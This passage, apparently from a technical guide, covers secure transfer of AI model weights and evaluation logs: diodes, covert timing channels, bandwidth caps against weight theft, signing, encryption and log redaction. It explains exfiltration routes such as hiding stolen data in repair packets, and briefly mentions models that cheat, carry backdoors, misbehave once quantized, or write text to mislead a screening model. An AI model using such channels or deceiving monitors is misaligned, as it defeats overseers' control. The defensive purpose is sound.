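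The sender can fix this just by changing the order of the packets. It sends the first packet from each of 100 blocks, then the second packet from each, and so on. A burst of 80 lost packets then removes at most one packet from any block, and the code can withstand a burst of 1,000. The receiver has to hold about 141 MB in memory while it waits for the blocks to fill.

Story and den Besten found that real packet losses come in clusters. On Linux, 99.99% of the packets missing in their baseline tests had reached the receiving computer, but the operating system's buffer overflowed because the program there read them too slowly. The default buffer holds 213 kB, which a 1 Gbit/s link can fill in under two milliseconds. A short pause in the program can therefore cause a run of packets to be lost even if the fibre works perfectly.

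They tested most settings 10,000 times, with a file of 1 gigabit (125 MB) each time:

| Program | Protection against loss | Intact transfers |
|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% |
| lidi, default setting | Repair data equal to 2% of the file | 99.29% |
| lidi | Repair data equal to 50% of the file | 100% |
| UDPcast, limited to 750 Mbit/s | 16 repair packets per 128 data packets | 99.87% |
| UDPcast, limited to 750 Mbit/s | 32 repair packets per 128 data packets | 100% |
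| pydiode | Every packet sent twice | 100% |

The reliable settings needed far more repair data than the 1% in the worked example, so an operator should improve the receiver before adding repair data. Story and den Besten had most success on Linux with larger packets and a separate thread for writing the data out, which let the program keep reading from the network. Sending more slowly did not always help. One version of their test program without the separate thread delivered 99% of its transfers intact at 1 Gbit/s but only 33% at 500 Mbit/s.

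Story and den Besten wrote pydiode, but they found that lidi was faster. Pydiode has an advantage for a secured site that must review all the software it installs, because it has only 1,887 lines of code and needs only Python's standard library. Lidi depends on nearly 900,000 lines written by others.

These tests can't establish that 1 TB of weights would arrive intact, because that is 8,000 times the size of the test file. Ten thousand successes are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would mean two or three failures per terabyte. A sensible operator would cut the file into 8,000 pieces, hash each one, and send the whole set twice. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one piece fails both times is below one in a thousand. At the speed Story and den Besten measured for lidi with 50% repair data, both passes would take a little over seven hours.

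The sending operator sees a completed transfer even when it fails at the other end, and the receiving operator may not notice the failure either. After a failed transfer, lidi's receiving program never exited, and one UDPcast receiver waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet. Pydiode sends a SHA-256 hash at the end, so its receiver can report a damaged file. With any of these programs, the receiving operator needs to know when to expect a transfer and how long to wait before declaring it failed.

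### Acknowledgements can carry information

Operators often want a small return signal that only confirms receipt. Malware on the receiving machine could leak data by varying the signal's timing, even if its content never changes. For example, it could answer after 10 milliseconds to send a 0 and after 20 milliseconds to send a 1. If the receiver acknowledges each gigabyte of a 1 TB transfer, the malware can send 1,000 bits, nearly enough for four 256-bit encryption keys. This method is far too slow for stealing the weights themselves, which would take 8 billion such transfers.

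Acknowledgements travel in the opposite direction to the files, so the danger they pose depends on which way the files move. Acknowledgements for weights sent into a classified network can carry its secrets out. Sending a log out of a secured environment lets acknowledgements in, which reopens the return path that a diode is meant to close.

A telephone call raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If the receiving operator lists ten missing pieces by number from a set of 8,000, malware that chose those pieces could convey just over 100 bits. If the operator says only "complete" or "incomplete", the malware can convey one bit, but the sender would have to resend the entire set after a failure, which is tolerable for a log and tedious for the weights.

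In 1993, Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed a compromise in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*. Their *pump* is a trusted device between a less sensitive network, called Low, and a more sensitive one, called High. It works as follows:

1. Low sends a message to the pump, which stores it in a buffer.
2. The pump delivers the message to High, and High acknowledges it to the pump.
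3. The pump keeps a moving average of how long High has recently taken to respond.
4. The pump acknowledges Low's message after a random delay based on that average.

The pump hides High's individual response times from Low, so malware on High can no longer signal one bit per message. The average response time still has to follow High's real speed, because otherwise Low would send too fast and fill the buffer. Malware could therefore still leak data by slowing High down long enough for Low to detect the change. If each detectable change took 100 messages, the 1,000 acknowledgements would carry about ten bits instead of 1,000.

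If High stops working, the buffer fills, and the acknowledgements Low receives slow down and then stop. An operator on the Low side can then tell that something is wrong, which is impossible with a diode. The pump suits deliveries into a classified network. It helps much less with a log coming out, because the log can carry far more secret information than any acknowledgement.

### Cross-domain solutions

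Military usage counts a diode as a type of cross-domain solution, as Story and den Besten do. The distinctive feature of a device that inspects files is that it ends the connection on one side and starts a new one on the other. A log might pass through it in five steps:

1. The inner side of the device receives the log and closes the connection, so no network packet from inside continues outwards.
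2. The device splits the log into transcripts and checks their format. It may allow only certain fields, for example, with a maximum length and a limited set of characters.
3. Filters search the text for forbidden content, such as classification markings or strings that look like passwords.
4. The device holds anything suspicious for a person to review and passes the rest to its outer side, in some designs through a built-in diode.
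5. The outer side opens a new connection to the recipient.

Devices that check the format of transferred data can identify vulnerabilities that devices examining only how packets travel would miss, according to NIST text reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues. A strict format also makes files harder to hide, since a transcript should not contain a spreadsheet.

This route suits readable data that crosses between networks of different sensitivity. Its content filter does little for weights, because it can check a weights file's structure but not its meaning. The device can also compare the file's hash with a list of approved hashes and reject any file that doesn't match. For weights, this simple check is probably more useful than any content filter, because it stops both altered models and wrong versions.

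The transfer device affects when files can be encrypted and signed. A device that filters content can't inspect an encrypted log, so the sender should either encrypt the log after inspection or let the device decrypt it. Some devices also rewrite files, for example by removing unusual characters, which invalidates any earlier signature. The operator can set the device to accept or reject files without changing them, or have the approvers sign the version the device outputs.

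The filters fail in two ways. They let through secrets worded in ways that no rule anticipates, and the operator sees an ordinary successful transfer. They also block harmless material, especially evaluation logs, because a transcript of a cyberattack test may contain the code that a malware filter is designed to stop. If the device held 2% of the example log, the operator would see a queue of 200 transcripts, which would take about 440 hours to read in full. That workload creates pressure to loosen the rules, so a sudden fall in the number of held files deserves as much attention as a sudden rise.

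### Links with an outbound cap

A cap on outbound data suits a site that must often send small files but holds something much larger that must not leave. It works even if nobody detects the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of how far language models can compress text, makes the basic argument that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network.

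The time needed to move a file is

$$t = \frac{8S}{cR}$$

where $S$ is its size in bytes, $R$ is the cap in bits per second and $c$ is the factor by which the sender, or a thief, has compressed it.

| Cap | 1 TB weights | Weights compressed fourfold | 2 GB log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 800 seconds | 200 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days | 4.4 hours |
| 127 kbit/s | 2 years | 6 months | 35 hours |
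| 32 kbit/s | 8 years | 2 years | 5.8 days |

An ordinary fast connection gives no useful protection, because someone could copy out the weights in less than a quarter of an hour. The bandwidth cap also has to be physical. If only a software setting limits a 10 Gbit/s port to 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who changes the setting can take the weights in 800 seconds.

**Compression** could cut the transfer time from 93 days to 23 if a thief were willing to accept a worse model, with each parameter rounded from eight bits to two. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences, but a developer should base those limits on the size of the smallest useful version of the model.

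The developer can compress its own files too, and text usually compresses much more easily than weights. If the log also shrinks fourfold, it is again one five-hundredth the size of the stolen file, and the developer can lower the cap without delaying its work. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further and placing the tightest limits on the most capable models. Such a model would send only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which would write the full text. That might work for routine questions, but an evaluation log has to preserve the original wording. Reviewers also need to inspect the log before compression, because compressed text looks like random data.

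**Small transfers** can add up to a full copy of the weights. A 1 Mbit/s link that stays open all year can carry about 3.9 TB. If the developer sends 200 logs a year at 2 GB each, the logs use about a tenth of that capacity. A thief using only the remaining capacity could remove the uncompressed weights in 103 days. If two weight enclaves had separate links, the thief could take half from each and finish in about half the time.

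A limit on total volume closes much of this gap. The device could open the link for one approved transfer and shut it after a set amount of data has passed. If the allowance for the 2 GB log is 3 GB, a thief can take an extra 1 GB each time and needs 1,000 transfers to steal 1 TB, which takes five years at 200 transfers a year. Fourfold compression reduces that to 15 months. If the allowance is 2.1 GB, the theft takes 50 years uncompressed or 12.5 years compressed. These figures exclude any data the thief hides in the log itself.

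When a diode carries the log, a large amount of repair data gives an intruder room to hide stolen data. Repair data at 50% adds 1 GB to the transfer, which the receiver ignores if every packet arrives. An intruder who controlled the sending computer could replace the repair data with stolen data, and an accomplice with access to the receiving computer could collect it. The receiving program should therefore recompute the repair packets from the finished file and raise an alarm if they differ from the ones it received.

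For a model that answers outside users, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which each outgoing message must match an incoming request. Malware can then send data only in reply to requests, so someone outside has to keep sending them. The rule requires a two-way connection, so it can't work through a data diode.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues ask each organisation to set its own threshold, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that theft becomes infeasible within "acceptable time scales". A developer could start with the period for which the weights would be worth stealing. If that is two years and a thief can compress the weights fourfold, the cap should be about 32 kbit/s, and an uncompressed log would take almost six days to transfer. That delay is workable for a quarterly report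 but would seriously hinder an incident investigation, so the developer should decide in advance who may approve a faster route.

The cap doesn't detect theft that stays within it, so the operator has to look for traffic when no approved transfer is running, or for transfers that take too long. At 1 Mbit/s, a 2 GB log should take about 4.4 hours. If it takes five, the link has carried about 250 MB of other data. Some of that may be ordinary network overhead, which the operator can measure beforehand with a harmless file. A cap that is too low for legitimate work is easier to notice, because files queue up. The example link can carry at most five logs a day, and staff with a deadline will ask for a higher limit. Any increase should need the same approval as a transfer, since a single day at 100 Mbit/s is enough to move the whole 1 TB.

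### Encrypted physical media

A disk is the practical route for weights that exceed the cap, and for any site with no outside connection. It is also fast. If two couriers take 24 hours door to door, the 1 TB file moves at an average of 93 Mbit/s. Copying it takes about half an hour at each end at 500 megabytes per second. But for a daily log, the couriers and manual checks would take far more effort than a capped link.

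A disk's capacity needs as much control as a link's speed. A 4 TB disk holding 1 TB of approved weights has room for another 3 TB of unapproved data. The sender should overwrite the whole disk before loading it, and a second person should check that it contains only the approved files.

A disk can also bring back malware from the destination if a courier returns it from Singapore and someone plugs it into the weight enclave in California. Story and den Besten describe carrying USB drives across an isolated boundary as cumbersome and insecure, and they cite work on ordinary USB devices that conceal attacks. Destroying the disk after loading, as the approval sheet requires, avoids this risk.

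Some failures are obvious, such as a late courier, a broken seal, an unreadable disk or a hash that doesn't match. But a thief may copy the disk in transit without leaving any sign, and then only the encryption protects the weights. Sending a spare disk on another flight guards against loss or damage, but it also gives a thief a second chance to copy the same file.

### How o3 reached Los Alamos

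The best-known hand-carried transfer of frontier weights went into a classified facility. In May 2025, people from OpenAI, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico in locked metal briefcases. The weights were to be installed on Venado, a supercomputer cut off from the internet. This account seems to come from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating published in April 2026 after visiting the laboratory that January.

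The weights may have arrived before Venado joined the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), a newsletter item from 11 June, described the move as still to come. Vox dates the move to August. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was running o3. It is therefore safer to say that the weights were bound for a classified network than that they were carried directly into one.

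The timing of the transfer affects what OpenAI's staff could do with the disks afterwards. They could not simply have taken back a disk that had been connected to a classified system. If they loaded the weights while Venado was still unclassified, they may have been able to take the disks back or erase them under ordinary rules. The public accounts don't make this clear.

The accounts also leave out most of what an auditor would want to know. Vox mentions briefcases but not the type or number of disks inside, whether OpenAI had encrypted the weights, or how the laboratory checked them on arrival. The laboratory named the model as o3, but the announcement from NNSA (2025), the federal agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, mentioned only OpenAI's "o-series" models. OpenAI and the laboratory may well have kept detailed private records, but outsiders can't tell which file they installed.

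The transfer gives little guidance on releasing logs because it was inbound. OpenAI had to protect its weights on the road, and the laboratory had to make sure the files were safe to load, but nobody had to check them for nuclear secrets. A transcript leaving Venado would need that check because the system's users now work with weapons data. Armed guards would help little with this. The transcript would have to go through the high-to-low procedure, with a reviewer who could recognise a secret in the model's answer.

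## Packaging weights and checking them on arrival

The public accounts of the Los Alamos transfer don't establish exactly which files the laboratory installed. A sender and a recipient can confirm this between themselves if the sender signs a list of the files and the recipient checks every file against it. This section uses the example of two couriers taking 1 TB of weights from California to Singapore on an encrypted disk.

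### The procedure

1. California freezes the *checkpoint*, a saved state of the model, by copying the approved version to storage that nobody can write to. Otherwise a training job could overwrite a file while another program is hashing it.
2. Staff list every file the model needs, then load the model from those files alone on a clean machine inside the weight enclave.
3. They hash the files and compare the results with the hashes of the approved version.
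4. Both approvers sign the transfer manifest.
5. Staff encrypt the files with a new key, which they use for this transfer only. They copy the result to the disk and record the hash of the encrypted copy.
6. The couriers take the disk, and the key stays in California.
7. Singapore checks the seals and the hash of the encrypted copy, then asks for the key.
8. Singapore decrypts the files, checks the manifest's signature and recomputes every hash, just before loading the model.
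9. Staff run a short test with prompts that both sites agreed beforehand. Identical files can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so the sites also need to agree how much difference is acceptable.
10. Both sites destroy their temporary copies, and Singapore enters the new copy in the register.

The second step catches files the sender forgot to include, which hashes can't do. A model needs its *tokenizer*, which splits text into the units the model reads, and a configuration file with the dimensions of its layers. It may also need an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour. If the developer's safety training is in an adapter and the sender leaves that adapter out, Singapore will run a model without that training.

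If a file goes missing after signing, the check fails. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this by signing a small IBM model and then deleting its configuration file. But if the sender accidentally left the file out before signing, the manifest doesn't list it and every check passes. Only loading and testing the model can then show that the file is missing.

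A manifest for the Singapore transfer might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Approved release version, with the date of approval |
| Files | Path, size and SHA-256 hash of every file, including tokenizer, configuration and adapters |
| Root hash | One hash that covers the whole list |
| Software | Version of the program that runs the model, and its settings |
| Origin and destination | Weight enclave in California to weight enclave in Singapore |
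| Approvals | Signatures of the weight custodian and the chief security officer |
| Key | Reference number of the encryption key, never the key itself |
| Test | Agreed prompts, expected answers and permitted differences |
| Validity | 14 days |

### Finding one bad piece in a terabyte

A single hash of the whole 1 TB would reveal that something had changed, but not where. A *hash tree* can locate the change. The sender cuts the weights into a million pieces of 1 MB and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

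$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}})$$

Hashing the hashes in pairs halves their number. The sender repeats this step until one hash remains, the *root*. Starting with a million hashes, this takes 20 rounds, because a million is slightly less than $2^{20}$. A change to any piece changes the root, so a signature on the root covers all the weights.

To check one piece, a recipient needs the signed root and the neighbouring hash at each of the 20 levels. These hashes total $20 \times 32 = 640$ bytes. The recipient hashes the piece, joins the result to its neighbour, hashes the pair and continues upwards. If the final result equals the signed root, the piece is genuine. An auditor could use this method to confirm that 1 MB of data belongs to the approved model without receiving the other 999,999 pieces.

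Suppose one piece becomes unreadable on the flight. Singapore builds its own tree and gets the wrong root. It asks California for the two hashes just below the root, sees which one differs from its own, and asks for the two hashes below that. After 20 rounds it has found the damaged piece, and California has sent 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. Sending the replacement piece takes eight seconds at 1 Mbit/s, whereas sending another disk would take a day.

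Singapore can skip the 20 rounds if the sender puts all million piece hashes on the disk, which takes only 32 MB. The hashes don't need a separate signature, because Singapore can recompute the root from them and compare it with the signed root.

Larger pieces shorten the list of hashes but slow repairs. The most widely supported model-signing software can hash large files in pieces, which are 1 GB by default according to Sigstore's *Releases*. The example weights would then need only 1,000 hashes, too few for a tree to save much. But replacing a damaged piece would take over two hours at 1 Mbit/s.

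### The OpenSSF signature format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for model signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a small signature file that sits beside the model and leaves the model unchanged. The signature file contains a list of files with their hashes, a signature over the whole list, and the material a recipient needs to check that signature, such as a certificate.

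Signing the list as a whole prevents an attacker from combining new weights with an old configuration file. If the developer signed each file separately, both signatures would still be valid.

OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group* (2026) lists the released specification as version 1.0. The software is numbered separately, and its version 1.1.1 was released on 10 October 2025 (Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025)). Mihai Maruseac, who leads the working group, said in July 2026 that version 1.2 would follow soon and version 2 was in preparation (OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026)).

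Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists IBM and Cohere as other adopters, though IBM still describes model signing as experimental in *Signature verification*, its instructions for the Granite models.

A signer can use a plain key pair, a certificate, or the open-source signing service Sigstore. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that expires within minutes and ties the signer's identity to a temporary key. The signer can be a person or an automated process.

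The recipient has to state which identity and which login provider it expects, because anyone with an account can produce a valid signature in their own name. To check Granite, for example, a user specifies an IBM e-mail address and IBM's own login service. The sender should supply the exact text, because a strict comparison treats different capitalization as a different identity, and IBM's instructions use capital letters in the address in one place but not in another.

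Sigstore's public service also records each signing in a public append-only log. For an unreleased model, the entry would reveal who signed something and when. A developer that wants to keep this private can run its own Sigstore service, which the library has supported since version 1.1.0, or sign with an ordinary certificate.

The transfer needs a manifest as well as the OpenSSF signature, because the signature doesn't record the destination or the approvals. Signed weights will still verify if someone forwards them to a third company, and so will last year's version if the developer signed it. The manifest should therefore include the signed model's root hash, and the recipient should check both the signature and the manifest.

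A recipient should also test its verification tool, because versions of the command-line program before 1.0.1 could report that a check had passed when it had failed. The recipient can delete a file from a small signed model, as Red Hat did, and confirm that the program rejects the model. A newer option makes the program ignore files in the folder that are not on the signed list. This is convenient for stray notes, but it would also let an attacker add a file that the model's software loads automatically. For a transfer of weights, staff should leave the option off and investigate any unlisted files.

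### Checking without an internet connection

A plain public key is the easiest option for an isolated site. Someone brings the key in beforehand, by a different route from the weights, and the verification program then needs nothing else from outside the site.

Sigstore signatures can also be checked offline. GitHub's *Verify attestations offline* lists four things to import for GitHub's own verification tool: the program, the signed files, the signature file and a *trusted root* file, which contains the signing service's public keys. Sigstore recommends getting the trusted root file through a separate channel, because an attacker who has taken over a signing service could also hand out false keys.

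A program that reads its key from the local disk may still try to use the network. The tool in NVIDIA's *Artifact verification* also checks the log entry by default, so it works offline only if the machine has already saved the trusted root. Operators should try the whole check with the network cable unplugged before relying on it.

Expired certificates cause trouble at isolated sites, where a machine's clock may also be wrong. Staff under pressure may be tempted to switch the check off. It is better for the sender to sign the same hashes again with a new certificate and send only the small signature file, since the weights haven't changed. Sigstore's certificates expire almost at once by design, so it relies on the log's timestamp as evidence that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

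A stolen signing key is much more serious, because the thief can sign altered weights that will pass every check. GitHub warns that an offline user won't learn about keys revoked since the trusted root file was made. So before loading the model, someone in Singapore should call the signer on a known number, ask whether the key is still good, and read back the root hash. If a key has been stolen, the developer must revoke it and compare everything signed since the theft with hashes it recorded elsewhere. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys, but a thief who takes over the signer's login can still sign as that person.

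### Unchanged, authentic and safe

Matching hashes show that the files are the ones on the list. A valid signature shows that someone who controlled the stated key or identity signed that list, but neither check shows that the model is safe.

A valid signature doesn't show that nobody altered the model before signing. Maruseac mentions a case in which interns sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting a checkpoint, from which the training then restarted. If a developer signed the resulting model, the signature would still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing the model as soon as possible after training and again on publication, so that a comparison reveals any change in between, but this can't detect sabotage during training.

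The SolarWinds attack is probably a better example of signing too late than of a leaked signing key, which is how the coalition uses it. The attackers inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result itself, so better protection of the key would not have stopped them.

A signature can also cover statements about the model, such as a test score. The Coalition for Secure AI says consumers can believe such a statement if they trust the signer and the signature is valid. That is a reasonable working rule, although a signed test result can still be false. The coalition goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A developer can sign a model that it trained carelessly, and the signature would be good evidence of who was responsible. The coalition also acknowledges elsewhere in the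 same paper that signing guarantees neither performance nor robustness.

The agreed prompts in step 9 can catch a wrong or incomplete model, but they are very unlikely to include the trigger for a backdoor. For assurance about backdoors, Singapore needs evidence about how the developer trained the model and who had access to it, and much more extensive testing.

### Converted and compressed copies

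Singapore may want to *quantize* the model, which means storing each number with fewer bits. Rounding the example weights from eight bits to four would reduce them to about 500 GB. Nearly every byte would change, so the hashes would not match. Converting the weights to a different file format can also change the hashes, even if every number stays the same, because the new format arranges the numbers differently.

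A failed check after a conversion therefore doesn't show whether the weights were legitimately compressed or tampered with. Singapore should verify the original before converting it, then sign a new manifest for the result. The new manifest should include the root hashes of both versions, the name and version of the conversion program, all its settings, and the identity of whoever ran it. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, a second person can repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare hashes. Otherwise, they can only compare the two models' behaviour.

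The new copy also needs its own safety tests. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantized, so the original's test results may not apply to the copy.

The current OpenSSF format holds one statement per signature file, so a model could have tens of these files after a long series of conversions. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by project contributor ralphbean, compares separate files with a single file that has one signed statement per line, all tied to the model's root hash. The single file would be tidier, but Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line. The transfer manifest can prevent this by listing the statements the recipient should expect.

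### Keeping the key away from the disk

The encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so staff in California can send it over a slow link as soon as the disk arrives. If the disk disappears on the way, they destroy the key, and whoever has the disk can't read it without breaking the encryption.

The sender should choose an encryption method that also detects changes. AES-GCM, a common one, can protect at most about 68 GB in one operation, so the software has to encrypt the 1 TB in at least 15 parts. The parts need numbers so that nobody can reorder them or leave one out unnoticed.

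California should not be able to release the key on one person's word. The SL5 draft, as described earlier, enforces dual authorization by splitting a secret between two people. Requiring both halves becomes a problem if one person is ill, so a company may prefer to make three shares, any two of which are enough. *Shamir's secret sharing* does this with a straight line:

$$f(x) = K + ax \pmod p$$

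Here $K$ is the key, $a$ is a random number and $p$ is a prime larger than any possible key. The three people receive $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and $f(3)$. Two points determine a line, so any two people can calculate $K$, while a single point is consistent with every possible key. If $K = 7$, $a = 5$ and $p = 11$, the shares are 1, 6 and 0. The first two people recover the key by computing $2 \times 1 - 6 = -4$, which equals 7 modulo 11.

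Combining their shares puts the whole key in one place, so they should do it inside a *hardware security module*, a device that uses keys without revealing them to the computer it is attached to. The developer's signing key should be kept in such a device too. The model-signing library supports these modules, but only with certain elliptic-curve keys, which a large quantum computer could break. An agency that requires post-quantum signatures would need another tool.

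The California site can wait for remote attestation from the machine in Singapore and then encrypt the key so that only that machine can decrypt it. The release service should also check that the approval hasn't expired, that the Singapore site has confirmed the seals, and that the encrypted copy has the right hash.

The message that delivers the encryption key may be the weakest point against an attacker who copies the encrypted data now to decrypt it later. AES with a 256-bit key should withstand quantum computers, but older public-key methods for delivering that key would not. The sender can use a post-quantum method or send the key on a smart card with a different courier.

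Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to keep keys in a dedicated component that the host computer can't read, and to decrypt data only inside the chip. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a trusted area in the main processor for part of this protection. Singapore still needs guards because attestation doesn't stop the physical attacks described earlier.

### Who held the disk

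A *chain of custody* is a record of who held an item, where and when, from dispatch to destruction. The person handing over the disk and the person receiving it should both sign each entry.

| Event | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Disk leaves the enclave | Serial number, capacity, hash of the encrypted copy, seal numbers |
| Couriers take the disk | Names, time, seal numbers checked by both sides |
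| Any stop or delay | Place, duration, who kept the disk in sight |
| Arrival | Time, photographs of the seals, hash of the encrypted copy |
| Loading | Time of key release, the machine that received the key |
| Destruction | Serial number, method, two witnesses |

If customs officers took the disk into another room for 40 minutes, the couriers should record the incident even if the seals look intact. Since copying may leave no trace, the team in California should then assume that a copy exists, destroy the key and send a new disk with a new key. This delays the transfer by a day or two, but the theft of a frontier model would do far more harm.

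Once California has released the key, a thief with a copy of the disk needs only that 32-byte key to decrypt the weights. Singapore should therefore store the weights encrypted with its own key, and both sites should destroy the transfer key after the test. Destroying it also makes any unknown copy of the disk unreadable, as long as nobody kept a copy of the key.

### Deleting the leftovers

By the end, temporary copies may remain in California's frozen storage, on the clean test machine, on the transfer disk and in the folder where Singapore decrypted the files. Automatic backups may have copied any of these.

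Ordinary deletion usually removes only a file's entry in the directory. Overwriting is better, but solid-state drives keep spare storage that the computer can't address directly, and old data can remain there. For encrypted weights, destroying every copy of the key is faster and more reliable. If a disk ever held unencrypted weights, physically shredding it is the safest choice.

A distant sender can test whether a device of known capacity has deleted the weights. The sender transmits enough random data to fill the device, then requests a hash of that data combined with a new random number. If the device returns the correct hash, the random data must still occupy its storage, which leaves almost no room for the weights. But the test works only if the device can't use another machine to produce the hash, and it can't detect copies of the weights that the recipient made elsewhere beforehand.

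No procedure can prove that a recipient has no other copy. A destruction certificate covers one disk, and even an honest recipient can sign it without knowing that a backup copied the files. Each site should suspend automatic backups of the folders it uses for a transfer and later search its storage for remaining copies. A search by hash finds only exact copies, so someone also has to identify any large file that is unaccounted for, which could be an encrypted or quantized version of the weights.

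## Reviewing evaluation results and logs before release

Hashes can show that a log arrived unaltered, but someone first has to decide what the release copy should contain. *Content review* means checking what a file reveals before it leaves the secured environment. For the log going to London, reviewers have to keep secrets out of the release copy without removing the evidence the evaluator needs. For many purposes they can release just a table of scores instead, but releasing less means the recipient has to take more on trust.

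### What a log can reveal

| Material | Example in a transcript | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The full text of an unpublished problem | Developers train on it, and later scores mean little |
| Hazardous technical detail | A working exploit, or a step missing from published work on a pathogen | A reader uses it |
| Personal data | The name and e-mail address of someone whose files the model opened | Loss of privacy, and perhaps a breach of data-protection law |
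| Credentials | A password or access key that still works | An intruder logs in |
| System design | Network addresses, sandbox settings, the computing budget for each task | Attackers learn where to probe, and rivals learn how the developer works |
| Model reasoning | The steps the model writes before it answers | A rival trains an imitation on them |
| Classified or export-controlled facts | Unpublished technology on a control list | A national-security breach or an unlicensed export |

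Some of the secrets in evaluation logs don't belong to the developer. If the developer ran an outside party's test, it should get that party's consent before sending the transcripts to anyone else, because the transcripts contain the test questions. If a reviewer finds a working password, the reviewer should delete it from the release copy, and its owner should cancel it because people who read the log earlier may have copied it.

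Sensitive details about system design are often the ones an evaluator most needs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators check what can leave an agent's environment and whether anyone would notice an escape. But it warns that developers may not want to show sandbox configurations and access controls even to evaluators working on site, because these details could help an attacker.

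### Harmless facts that add up

A reviewer who checks each item separately can release items that together reveal a secret. Suppose the developer publishes that its model completed 6,200 of the 10,000 tasks. It later sends London the 9,800 cleared transcripts, of which 6,050 record successes. Anyone with both sets of figures can subtract one from the other and learn that the model succeeded at 150 (75%) of the 200 withheld tasks, which were the tests on pathogens and cyberattacks.

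Statisticians call this *differencing*. The developer could have prevented it by publishing a score for the same 9,800 tasks. Other combinations are harder to anticipate. For instance, a rival could use a transcript's length and its start and end times to calculate the model's working speed, and might then estimate the model's size or the hardware it runs on.

The reviewer therefore needs a list of everything the organisation has already released, including files it sent to other recipients. Even with that list, a complete check is difficult. In *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022) describe software that screens the results of health research. They did not include a check for differencing because the rules for such checks are often unclear and someone would have to find all the other outputs to compare.

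### Five grades of release

| What the recipient gets | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A pass or fail | Who made the statement, and which threshold they used | Everything about the test |
| Aggregate scores | The arithmetic, and whether the scores justify the pass | The grading, and that the scores include every run |
| Selected excerpts | Whether the sender has interpreted these passages fairly | That the excerpts are genuine and typical |
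| Redacted transcripts | The grading of whatever is visible, and behaviour the sender didn't report | That the hidden parts would not change the result |
| The full log | The grading of every run, faults in the test, and the model's stated reasoning | That the log is genuine and complete |

Excerpts can show that something happened, but not how often. One genuine excerpt of a model cheating is enough to disprove a claim that it never cheats. But after reading excerpts of good behaviour from fifty transcripts out of 10,000, a reviewer would still know very little about the rest.

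Aggregate scores can reveal individual results if they cover too few tasks. If the category "toxin production" contains a single task, the category score reveals that task's result. Health researchers commonly require each published figure to cover a minimum number of people. A developer can similarly set a minimum number of tasks per category and merge any category that falls below it with another.

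Different recipients can get different levels of detail from the same log. A developer might publish aggregate scores, send redacted transcripts to the evaluator in London, and let a regulator read the full log in a supervised room. Reading on site reduces the risk of copying, but a reader can still remember a password or a short recipe.

### A review procedure

1. Before the test, the sender and recipient agree in writing on what the sender may remove and for which reasons. Nobody knows the results yet, so it is harder to invent a reason that happens to cover a bad one.
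2. Software screens every transcript and marks it "pass", "review" or "fail". It looks for strings shaped like passwords, for names and network addresses, for the text of protected questions and for hazardous subjects.
3. People read whatever the software has flagged, and a random sample of what it passed. Specialists handle the hazardous material, because a general reviewer may not recognise the important step in a procedure.
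4. The reviewer replaces each removed passage with a visible marker that gives the reason, such as "[credential 3 removed]". The same item gets the same label throughout, so a reader can see that the model used one password in two places.
5. A second approver, who made none of the deletions, compares the release copy with the original. This person looks for secrets that remain and for deletions that have no valid reason.
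6. The sender gives the recipient a summary with the number of withheld transcripts, the number of deletions for each reason, and a statement of whether any of them affects the conclusions.

A "pass" from the software should not be enough to release anything. In the toolkit by Preen and colleagues, a pass means only that the output has met a minimum set of checks that staff would otherwise make by hand. A language model could do some of the screening and would catch secrets that a keyword search misses. But a transcript may contain text that misleads the screening model, perhaps because the tested model wrote it for that purpose, so the screening model should not be able to approve a release.

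Drawing a black box over text in a PDF can leave the words underneath, where anyone can copy them. To redact text, the reviewer should delete it, export a new file and search that file for the removed strings. Any marker left in its place shouldn't show the exact length of the removed text, since the length may be enough to identify a short name.

### How many transcripts to read

If a fraction $p$ of the records contain an error, the chance that a random sample of $n$ records includes at least one is

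$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance when 1% of the records are wrong, the reviewer needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The sample therefore has to contain 299 records. The formula assumes a very large log. For exactly 10,000 transcripts, 294 would be enough, but rarer errors need far bigger samples:

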